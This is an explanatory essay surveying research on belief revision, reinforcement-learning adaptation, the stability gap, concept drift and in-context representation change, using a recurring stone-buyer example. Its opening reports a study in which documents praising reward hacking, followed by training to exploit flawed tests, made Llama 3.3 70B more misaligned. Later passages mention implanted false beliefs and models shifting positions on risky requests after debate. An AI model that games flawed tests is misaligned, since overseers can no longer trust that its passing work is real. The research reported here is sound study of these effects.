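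Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from an implanted belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debates. But after further training taught it to exploit flawed tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

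Documents could still steer later learning when they didn't have to replace an existing association. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to hack adopted those views. They conclude that the method can reliably add associations but that using it to replace existing ones has unpredictable effects, at least with the amounts of data they used.

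Some of what the model had learned earlier survived the new training, as it did in the models whose party preference had been reversed, but the model did not necessarily remain coherent. It kept both an old association and a new belief that implied opposite judgements of the same behaviour. A revision may therefore create conflicts because it leaves old structure in place. Tests of belief depth can miss these conflicts if they cover only the new fact.

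### New facts in old concepts

Almost all of these experiments teach claims that use concepts the model already has. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F needs no new concept of a cake, an oven or a temperature. Even the inverse-cube law changes only how gravity depends on distance. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated factual beliefs, and that some uses would require implanting connected systems of beliefs or beliefs about what is good. The moral-personhood experiment comes closer to revising a concept because it changes which things count as persons, but it still relies on an existing concept of a person.

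A better example would be the reclassification of Pluto as a dwarf planet, which Luo and colleagues mention as a change that spread through textbooks and school lessons. Besides learning something new about Pluto, astronomers changed what "planet" meant, so every statement about planets needed checking. Synthetic documents could teach a model a similar change, such as a fictional discovery that splits a familiar material into two kinds, as happened with jade.

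None of these experiments counted preference cycles before and after the change. They measured whether a model stated the new fact, used it, defended it or became misaligned, and any of these could change while the cycle rate stayed the same. A model could also believe a fact deeply and still make cyclic choices about the things that fact concerns.

Adding such a count would be fairly easy, because the researcher decides when the revision happens and can save checkpoints throughout it. In the experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, a false belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If conflicting beliefs are the main cause of cycles, the cycle rate should peak in that range, when the model uses the old belief for some choices and the new one for others, and then fall as the new belief replaces the old one. If the loss of old concepts is the main cause, the rate should stay high even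 after the model has fully accepted the change.

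## Experiments on learners whose environment or task changes

A language model that has only partly learned a new price may still use the old one in some choices. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and receiving rewards, can make a similar mistake even after learning the new price perfectly, because many of them store value estimates based on the old one. Researchers can change such an agent's environment at a chosen moment and watch how its behaviour adjusts. These experiments measure reward or accuracy, not preference cycles, but they show in detail how agents can keep using old estimates after the facts have changed.

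### How stored values go out of date

An agent with a world model could work out the value of every option afresh each time it chooses. To save effort, many agents instead store a value V for each state (each situation they can be in) and update it from the state that comes next:

V(s) = r + V(s′)

Here r is the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Most agents also discount later rewards slightly, which doesn't matter for this example.

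Suppose the stone buyer has a spare block to sell. It would fetch $100 in the city or $50 locally. Shipping it to the city costs $10 by boat. By road, it costs $15 to reach a depot and another $15 to get from there to the city. Then the city price falls to $40. The buyer finds out when it next ships a block by boat, and it corrects its values for the city and the boat but not for the depot or the road.

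| | Before the fall | After one trip by boat | After updating the depot | After updating the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sale | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Boat | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Depot | 85 | 85 | 25 | 25 |
| Road | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Local sale | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The boat and the road lead to the same market, and the boat is $20 cheaper. Yet after the boat trip, the road's stored value is $40 higher than the boat's, so the buyer sends its next block by road and makes $10. Without any update, it would have stayed with the boat and made $30, so a correct but local update made its choice worse. The order of the remaining updates also matters. If the buyer updates the road before the depot, it subtracts $15 from the depot's old value of 85 and gets 70 again.

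A cycle appears if the buyer uses stored values for some comparisons and fresh reasoning for others. Stored values alone can't form one, because each option has a single number. When the buyer compares the boat with the road, it may notice that both go to the same market and choose the cheaper boat. But it uses stored values to choose the road over a local sale (70 to 50) and a local sale over the boat (50 to 30). The cycle lasts until the road's stored value reflects the price change.

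### Changing one reward and testing everywhere else

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains, the experimenter first trains an action that earns an outcome, then makes the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, while a habitual one continues.

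*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) presents a related test for reinforcement-learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points on opposite sides, T1 and T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so from most places the agent should head for T1. The researchers then lower T1's reward to 1 and, for a while, always start the agent near T1, behind a one-way passage, so it can learn about the new reward but sees nothing else of the environment. Finally, the agent trains across the whole environment again, and the researchers measure how much training it needs before it reliably heads for T2.

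An ideal agent needs no further training, because it already knows how to reach T2 and only has to replan. In a small grid world, a simple agent that replanned completely at every step also needed none, even when it had learned its world model slowly. "Regret" counts the training steps an agent needs, weighting each step by the share of test runs the agent is still failing. It was about 1,700 steps for an agent with the same kind of world model that updated only the value of its current state, and about 39,500 for Q-learning, a standard method without a world model.

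The researchers also tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned world model and had set records on Atari games. On a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, its best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for a simpler method without a world model. MuZero had clearly learned something it could reuse, but it fell short of the ideal even though the task was very easy.

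Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. An agent now passes if it performs nearly as well as possible across the whole environment while it is still training only near T1. They compared three simple agents that had learned the first task about equally well:

- One predicted a single step ahead and kept updating the values of randomly chosen states. It passed.
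- One made the same predictions but updated only the value of its current state, so the change never spread beyond the area around T1. It failed.
- One predicted two steps ahead. Its predictions silently assumed that it would go on behaving as it had under the old rewards, and it failed too.

The two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end point, and usually earned nothing. An agent with no world model did better, because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1. The agent that updated only its current state probably moved back and forth because values just outside the area around T1 still reflected the old reward of 4, while those inside had fallen. It would head towards T1, then turn back at the edge of that area.

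Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two neural-network agents that learn world models from images, and both failed. These agents train their world models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the researchers kept the buffer's contents, old records of T1 interfered with the new ones. If they emptied it when the reward changed, the world model learned the new reward but forgot the rest of the environment.

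### Forgetting only what has changed

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) offers a solution, a replay buffer that discards old experience only from the neighbourhood of new experience. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1, a compromise between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted T1's reward correctly but forgot T2's. With local forgetting, it predicted both rewards roughly correctly, and both DreamerV2 and PlaNet passed the test.

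In the grid world, agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible performance soon after the change and then got worse. At first, their buffers held enough new records of T1 to outweigh the old ones, along with useful records of everywhere else. As training near T1 continued, those other records dropped out. An agent can therefore seem to have adapted to a change and then get worse, and a single test shortly after the change would not detect the decline.

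Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the world model into separate models for each part of the environment. When a reward looked wrong, the agent retrained only the model for that part. The researchers also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the ground around T1 slippery, which changed the effects of actions as well.

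These methods produce the pattern that the carry-over hypothesis predicts, but they were designed to. They also depend on identifying which experience a change affects, which is easy in LoCA because the change happens in one place. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues taught their agents a measure of distance at the start and then kept it fixed, which they say wouldn't be enough if the layout of the environment changed too. When concepts change, there may be no comparable measure of distance, as Steele and Stefánsson's film example suggests.

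World models have improved a great deal since these studies but still have a similar weakness. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained several recent world models on standard tasks, then changed the goal but not how the environment works. In one task, the agent must push a block into position, so in the training examples an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can then learn to predict movement towards the block whatever action it is given. When the goal became avoiding the block, the model performed poorly, even though avoiding it takes only ordinary movement. Models that received the true positions of objects instead of images also got worse when the goal changed, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

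None of these studies tested a language model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes two ways to run the devaluation test on a language-model agent. The experimenter could set the reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Comparing the two would be informative here, because an agent might stop pursuing the outcome when told about the change but continue out of habit when it has to notice the change itself. The paper also warns that behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism, because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways.

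### Recomputing old values

If an agent has kept a record of the states it visited, it can re-evaluate them with its latest world model. The original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), introduced a variant that does this. In 80% of its updates, the variant uses the results of new searches from old states as training targets for its policy. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the idea by saying that stored data "are not frozen labels".

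Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, extended the method by training MuZero entirely on another agent's records of 46 Atari games. It reached a median score of 265%, where 100% matches the agent that produced the records. The same network reached 54% when it learned to imitate the recorded actions. This shows that recomputed values can be much better than old ones, but the games didn't change during training, so it doesn't show that recomputed values repair the damage from a change.

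Recomputing after a change works only if it doesn't reuse outdated facts. Suppose the stone buyer has a record of shipping a block by road before the city price fell. Adding up everything in the record gives −15 − 15 + 100 = 70, the same outdated value as before. Using only the first payment from the record and then calculating the depot's value with the current world model gives −15 + 25 = 10, which is correct.

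EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), similarly uses fewer rewards from older records, then estimates the remaining value with a new search. Its successor, described in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), relies more heavily on futures simulated with the newest model. Both methods are designed to correct for changes in the agent's own behaviour, but they should also reduce the influence of rewards that no longer apply. They make value estimates depend more on the world model, so an error in the model affects those estimates more.

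Some agents need to recompute values even when the environment stays the same. They train their world model to be most accurate where errors would affect their value estimates, so the model and the values depend on each other. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that if such an agent updates its model several times in a row, its value estimates no longer fit the model. It proposes updating the values between changes to the model.

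### When a readout no longer fits its features

An agent's values can also go wrong when it doesn't store them in a table. In a neural network, the early layers turn an input into features, and a final layer, or readout, turns the features into an answer. Suppose the stone buyer's network describes each block by two numbers, toughness and then colour, and its readout doubles the first number and adds the second. A block with toughness 3 and colour 1 scores 7, and a block with toughness 1 and colour 3 scores 5.

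Now suppose further training makes the early layers give the same two numbers in the opposite order. The readout still doubles the first number, so the tough block scores 5 and the colourful one scores 7. The buyer's preference has reversed, although its network has lost no information. Doubling the second number instead would restore the old scores.

This suggests that a researcher can find out what a network has lost by freezing its early layers and fitting a new readout. If the old performance returns, the features had survived and the only problem was that the old readout no longer matched them. Otherwise, the features have changed in a way that loses information.

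### The stability gap

Mismatches of this kind may explain part of a common pattern in continual learning, where one network learns a series of tasks. Researchers used to test such networks mainly at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange and colleagues tested them throughout training and found that performance on old tasks often fell sharply when a new task began and then recovered. They called this temporary drop the stability gap. It appeared with several leading methods across seven benchmarks and was larger when the new task was less like the old ones.

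The gap can appear even if the network keeps training on all the old data, as a small calculation shows. Let x be the number that the early layers use to represent jade, and y the number that the readout treats as jade. The old task requires x and y to match, so its error is (x − y)². The new task requires x to be 1, so its error is (x − 1)². Both numbers start at 0, and training reduces the sum of the two errors by gradient descent with a step size of 0.25.

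| Step | x | y | Error on the old task | Error on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

At step 0 the old task has no error, so the first training step depends only on the new task. That step moves x away from y, which creates an error on the old task. Training starts moving y toward x only after this error appears. Eventually both numbers reach 1 and both errors disappear. If x and y had moved together, the old task's error would have stayed at zero.

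Real networks seem to behave similarly. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) cites evidence that much of the temporary forgetting comes from the final layer, and an argument that training could in principle take a path on which the error never rises. The drop in performance also gets smaller if the new task arrives gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) slowly raised the weight of new examples from zero while an image classifier learned new classes, which substantially reduced the drop.

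*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to a change of representation. Agents learned to balance a pole using four measurements, such as its angle and speed. Each new task mixed the four measurements in a different way, without losing information, and kept the physics, possible actions and rewards the same. The agents therefore only had to learn a new description of a familiar problem. They also kept practising with the old descriptions.

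All four learning methods still showed a sharp drop on an earlier task after at least one switch, followed by partial or complete recovery. For two of the methods, agents with weights on a straight line between an agent's weights before and after learning a new task did about as well on the first task as the agents at either end. The drop therefore came from the path training took and wasn't necessary for learning the new description.

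This is good evidence that a new way of describing the world can temporarily disrupt an agent's behaviour even when its goals haven't changed. But the agents added a description without replacing the old one, and a label marked which description was in use. A stone buyer that learns that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, has to stop treating it as one, which could disrupt its behaviour for longer.

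A drop doesn't prove that anything important has changed, either. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that other researchers have seen the gap even when all tasks came from the same distribution. A study of preferences would therefore need a control in which the model gets the same amount of new training without a new concept.

### Lost abilities in language models

The gap also appears in language models. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024), researchers continued training a language model on medical text. Its performance on general tasks fell and then rose again, while its predictions of medical text improved throughout. The researchers' explanation, which resembles the small calculation above, is that training at first mostly adapts the model to medical text. The pressure to restore general ability grows as that ability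 declines, and the pressure to change weakens as the model learns the medical material.

We can't tell from a V-shaped curve alone whether the model recovered its old ability or learned it again. As with a second fall in the cycle rate, relearning much faster than the first time would suggest that something useful had survived. Liu and colleagues found evidence of this kind in their work on party preferences, where it was much easier to restore a preference that had been reversed than to create it in models that had never held it. However, they measured how many answers switched, not how many steps the switch took.

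*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes three ways new training can interact with old knowledge. In collision, new updates overwrite what the old knowledge depends on. In isolation, the model puts new knowledge in separate components, which protects the old but makes it harder for either to help the other. In fusion, the model combines new and old knowledge.

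Isolating old preferences from new ones can make a learner's choices inconsistent, and a test of forgetting would miss this. If the stone buyer kept its old ranking in one component and its new one in another, and the wording of an offer determined which it used, it would remember both perfectly. But if the rankings differed, a dealer could word offers to lead it through a cycle of trades.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

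Outside the laboratory, learners aren't told when a new task begins. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, such as between a jadeite block's features and its price. "Concept" here means that relation, so drift can happen without any change in the learner's own concepts. Drift can be sudden, as when a new quarry opens and the price of jadeite halves overnight; gradual, as when the price falls by a dollar a week; or recurring, as when the price falls every winter and recovers every spring.

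One way to detect sudden drift is to watch for a lasting rise in the learner's prediction errors. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, did this with a running total, S:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + z − 0.5)

Here z is how far the latest error lies above its recent average, in standard deviations. The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. If errors suddenly settle 2.5 standard deviations above their earlier average, S rises by 2 each time and triggers the alarm at the fifth reading. If errors rise so slowly that z stays below 0.5, S never builds up. Ignoring these small rises prevents false alarms while the agent is still learning, but it can also cause the method to miss gradual drift.

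Yang tested it on a simulated walking robot whose gravity suddenly doubled. The alarm went off 200 to 1,000 simulation frames after the change in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms. Yang separately compared three responses, each starting at the moment of the change. The table shows the average reward.

| Response to doubled gravity | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
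| Keep all old data and the world model | 268 | 256 |
| Discard most old data, keep the world model | 323 | 459 |
| Restart the part of the world model that predicts what happens next | 171 | 441 |

The third response is to deliberately reset the agent's world model, its knowledge of how its environment works. The reset made performance crash again, while the agent that kept its outdated world model recovered much faster. The old model was wrong about gravity but was still a better starting point than none. Both agents ended up performing about equally well, so the advantage was only in speed. The results come from one task and three runs that shared a starting point, although weakening the robot's motors instead of changing gravity produced the same pattern.

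Discarding data isn't always wise. When gravity rose by only half, the robot did better if it kept everything. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with a formula for the best weight to put on old data in a simple estimate:

weight on old data = (σ²/n₁) ÷ (M² + σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁)

M is the size of the change, σ² is the variance of the noise, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of old and new observations. Suppose the stone buyer has seen 100 old sales in the city and four new ones, and individual prices have a standard deviation of $10. If the average price hasn't changed, the old sales should get 96% of the weight. That share should fall to 49% if the average has changed by $5, and to less than 1% if it has changed by $60.

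Whether the change lasts also matters. Yang and colleagues weakened a walking robot's motors, either permanently or in alternating periods, and compared several ways of choosing which past data to train on.

| | All past data | Recent data only | A varied sample of past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Motors alternately weaker and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
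| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Using only recent data worked much better than using the full history after a permanent change, but much worse when the old conditions kept returning. The varied sample did well in both cases but hurt performance when nothing changed. With a different learning algorithm, discarding old data barely helped after permanent damage. It may have helped when friction fell over time, the closest case to gradual drift, but the result was too uncertain to tell.

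Noticing a change was also easier than responding to it well. In five runs with a permanent change, a detector found it every time, but a program using the detector's output made the right decision about old data in only three.

Old preferences may be worth keeping for the same reason as old data. If some dealers still sell "jade" without saying which mineral it is, a buyer that had discarded its ranking of jade, agate and soapstone would have to work out that ranking again. Keeping the old ranking is safe as long as the buyer uses it only when the dealer doesn't specify the mineral.

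### Lower reward and lower coherence

None of these experiments measured a cycle rate, so the reset index cannot be calculated from them. Reward and accuracy are poor substitutes because they compare an agent with an outside standard, whereas coherence concerns how its preferences fit together. The agent without a world model that kept walking to T1 was badly wrong about T1's value, but it could still have ranked every state consistently. The network whose readout mixed up toughness and colour still ranked every block on a single scale.

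Even the agents that moved back and forth between the end points may have had no preference cycles, since they stored a single number for each state. Their values no longer agreed with their world models, which is a different kind of inconsistency. They kept moving back and forth because the values of neighbouring states reflected different rewards for the same end point.

That disagreement produces preference cycles only if the agent uses different methods to compare different pairs of options, as the buyer did by reasoning afresh about the boat and the road but using stored values for everything else. Simple reinforcement-learning agents usually score every option in the same way. A language model is more likely to mix methods, since it can reason at length about one pair and answer from habit about another.

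Most of the changes were also smaller than a conceptual revision. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish planning within a world model from revising the model when better planning can't fix its errors. The agents in these experiments changed their models, but mostly by correcting a reward or the effect of an action within a fixed set of states. Even these changes often failed to spread, which suggests that replacing the states themselves would leave more values out of date. The agents that did recover were still being corrected by training, and a language model whose concepts change in the middle of a conversation might not get that correction.

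## Changes of representation within a single context

A language model can pick up a new concept without training. If a prompt announces a new product called "strawberry", the model can treat the word as a product name for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. It changes the model's activations (the temporary numbers it computes from the input text) but not its weights. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much these activations reorganise when a prompt gives familiar words new roles.

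### Familiar words in a new arrangement

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid at random, ignoring their meanings. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving from each word to one of its neighbours and recording each word. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list. To predict the next word, the model had to infer which words were neighbours.

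The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest stretch of the list and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list got longer, the words' positions formed the grid. In another test, the words were arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

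To measure the fit between activations and arrangement, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. Suppose four words form the line apple–car–bird–water, and each activation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 5, 1 and 6, the energy is 25 + 16 + 25 = 66. If they change to 0, 2, 4 and 6, the energy falls to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. It would be zero if every word had the same number, but in the plots the words stayed apart.

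The energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Larger grids needed longer lists to reach this point. The reorganisation was therefore abrupt, more like replacing a set of concepts than adjusting a probability.

The days of the week were a harder case, because language models already represent them as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in shuffled order on a new ring. The calendar ring stayed intact in the two strongest directions of variation, and the shuffled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with a long enough list, the model predicted the shuffled neighbours well, so the new structure could guide its answers without displacing the old one.

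If the stone buyer's concepts behaved like this, learning that jade is two minerals would add a distinction between jadeite and nephrite but leave the concept "jade" in place. The old ranking of jade would still be available, and the buyer could use either the old or the new structure for each choice.

### New structure that a model may not use

The model may not have used its new map to solve the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points to a simpler method. An induction circuit is a group of components that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Every step of a random walk leads to a neighbour, so this rule gives valid answers without a map. When the researchers disabled these components, the model did much worse.

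Park and colleagues tested a cruder form of copying. If Llama had only repeated neighbours it had already seen, its accuracy would have followed the chance that a given word had appeared before. On a ring of 50 words, that chance is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, after 100 random draws. The model's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which didn't match that prediction or a version requiring the word to have appeared twice. But this doesn't rule out an induction circuit, which may be unreliable at first and improve with more examples.

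Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, ran a stricter check with Gemma 2 27B and a grid of 36 words, using five-word walks that contained no run of four words from earlier in the text. The model scored almost as well on these as on walks it had seen before, so it wasn't replaying long stretches. However, an induction circuit needs only single steps, and nearly all of those would have occurred somewhere in a walk of about a thousand words.

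The same study measured how sharply the path of activations turns from one word to the next. On natural text and grid walks, the path became straighter with more context, and the model's predictions improved along with it. When the context consisted of separate questions and answers, the path didn't straighten consistently, and straightening was unrelated to whether the model solved the task. A model can therefore learn from its context without its path of activations becoming straighter.

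Models can also represent a new structure without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result of Park and colleagues in four other models, then tested whether those models could use the new structure. When the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, the models continued it reliably. When the same walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in its reply, they often failed, although their activations reflected the grid at least as well as in the first case.

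In a second, harder test, the prompt followed the walk with several examples of a hidden rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models scored about 40% at best on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but couldn't reliably apply it to a map they had inferred themselves. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, had some success when the words formed a line and almost none when they formed a grid.

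Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert. An inert distinction would not affect an agent's preferences. The stone buyer's activations might separate jadeite from nephrite perfectly while the buyer still ranked both as "jade". A researcher who looked only at the activations would record a conceptual revision followed by full carry-over, even though the revision had never affected the buyer's choices.

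### Context moves some concepts more than others

Conversations can produce something like the local damage that the carry-over hypothesis predicts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using Gemma 3 27B's activations. They included examples in which the user had declared it "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the classifier wouldn't just detect whichever answer the conversation called for.

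They then fed the model ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether it was conscious, and in another it praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. To summarise the classifier's output, they added up a margin over all questions:

margin = Σ (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

The margin stayed positive for general science questions in both conversations but became negative for questions on the topic under discussion. The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct. For questions about the model's own consciousness, it counts the answer that the model has none as correct.

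| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The damage was mostly local, although a conversation in which the model claimed to be a god also affected its answers about what it was.

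Lampinen and colleagues conclude, however, that the model was playing a role and that its representations changed to fit, so its beliefs probably didn't change. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the classifier's scores swung back and forth with each speaker. A stone buyer that had learned about the two minerals wouldn't forget them whenever someone else spoke. Science fiction stories, which the prompt presented as fiction, also had much less effect than conversations.

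The result also makes beliefs harder to measure. Slocum and colleagues used similar classifiers to judge whether a model believed an implanted fact. If the activations that stand for "true" can change their meaning during one conversation, a classifier trained before a revision may be inaccurate afterwards, and its scores could jump suddenly even if the model's beliefs haven't changed.

Even a change of framing shifts a model's representations of some concepts more than others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how 23 models represent words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, the words' sensory properties or the feelings they evoke. The words did not all shift by the same amount or in the same direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to shift less, and abstract words shifted in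 more varied directions than concrete ones. These correlations were modest, but the shifts were similar enough across models that those in one model helped to predict those in another.

Many values rest on abstract words such as "fairness" and "harm", so they may be more sensitive to framing than preferences among kinds of stone. This is a conjecture, because Hu and colleagues measured representations, not choices. If it holds, an agent that made some comparisons in one framing and some in another could end up with cyclic preferences, for the same reason as an agent that switches between two translation maps.

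### Choices that mix old and new facts

When old and new structures coexist, the main risk to coherence is that an agent uses the old one for some choices and the new one for others. The best evidence that models mix them concerns facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer correctly, a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

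The main test gave the models a premise and asked a cause-and-effect question with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise matched their stored knowledge. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted their stored knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, and the answers alternated between the stored fact and the premise. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped a great deal with added facts but very little with contradictions.

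A model may resist a premise because its developers trained it to stick to the facts, and supposing something for the sake of argument isn't the same as learning that it is true. But alternation at this rate would be very damaging if it affected preferences. Suppose the stone buyer reads in its prompt that nephrite's price has risen from $100 to $200, while soapstone sells for $120 and agate for $150. As before, it forms a cycle if it uses the new price against agate and the old one against soapstone. If it uses the new price in each comparison with probability q, the chance of this is:

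P(cycle) = q(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, the buyer forms a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as if it had flipped a coin for every comparison. If q is 0.9, it forms one 9% of the time. Cycles appear only because the change moves nephrite past both other stones. If its price had risen to $130, only one comparison would have been in doubt and no cycle could have formed. Large revisions are therefore more likely to cause cycles than small ones, even for an agent that is equally forgetful about both.

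### Several updates in a row

Mixing gets worse when a fact changes repeatedly. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models texts that repeatedly changed a variable's value, then asked for the current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of that variable. GPT-4o handled more revisions but still sometimes failed after 64 revisions. It made no mistakes on texts of the same length without revisions.

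Newer models often failed on harder material. The researchers wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked the models questions such as which parcel was now in a certain slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state.

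The smaller models still retained the current value. When Qwen gave an outdated answer in a dialogue about a user's preferences, a classifier reading its activations still assigned the current value an average probability of about 85%. The problem lay in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. Qwen gave old values a larger share of attention when it failed than when it succeeded.

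Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Suppose the current value gets twice as much attention as each old one. With k old values, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(current) = 2 ÷ (2 + k)

That is 67% with one old value, 33% with four and 17% with ten. The current value is still as easy to find, but the old ones outnumber it. An agent that revised its concepts several times in one conversation could therefore become less consistent with each revision, even if any single revision would have done little harm.

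Redirecting attention towards the current value raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on direct questions from 42% to 89% without training. The method requires a program that can already identify the current value, which is feasible for a list of meal preferences but much harder for a change in concepts. Repeating the current value just before the question worked better in some models and less well in others. Old values could also regain influence. Moving a remark that an earlier preference was out of date closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 15% to 37%. A dealer might therefore confuse the stone buyer just by mentioning what it used to prefer.

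### A user's preferences and the model's own

Many of these tests concern what a user wants, which for the model is a fact about the world. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), simulated users talk to an assistant for six months. Some of their preferences change after a life event, such as becoming a chief executive. The users mention the event but don't say what they now prefer. The best of 25 models answered 52.8% of the five-option questions correctly. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated one more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points.

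In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) distinguish between users who change their minds because of evidence and users whom the model has nudged into a new opinion. They found that models that adapted strongly to the user tended to drift with the user, while models that kept closer to the facts missed genuine changes of mind.

An assistant that misjudges its user can still have coherent preferences, since it may consistently want to serve the user but be wrong about how. If it remembered the user's new taste for some choices and the old taste for others, its purchases could form a cycle, but the cause would be faulty recall, not a conflict among its own values.

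Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied whether models' own positions change. They asked a model for its view, had it debate another model or read up to 80,000 words by political authors, and then asked again. The debates were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, and the survey questions after the reading were about political issues such as gun control. They also gave the models practical tasks in which each action implied a position. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

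| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

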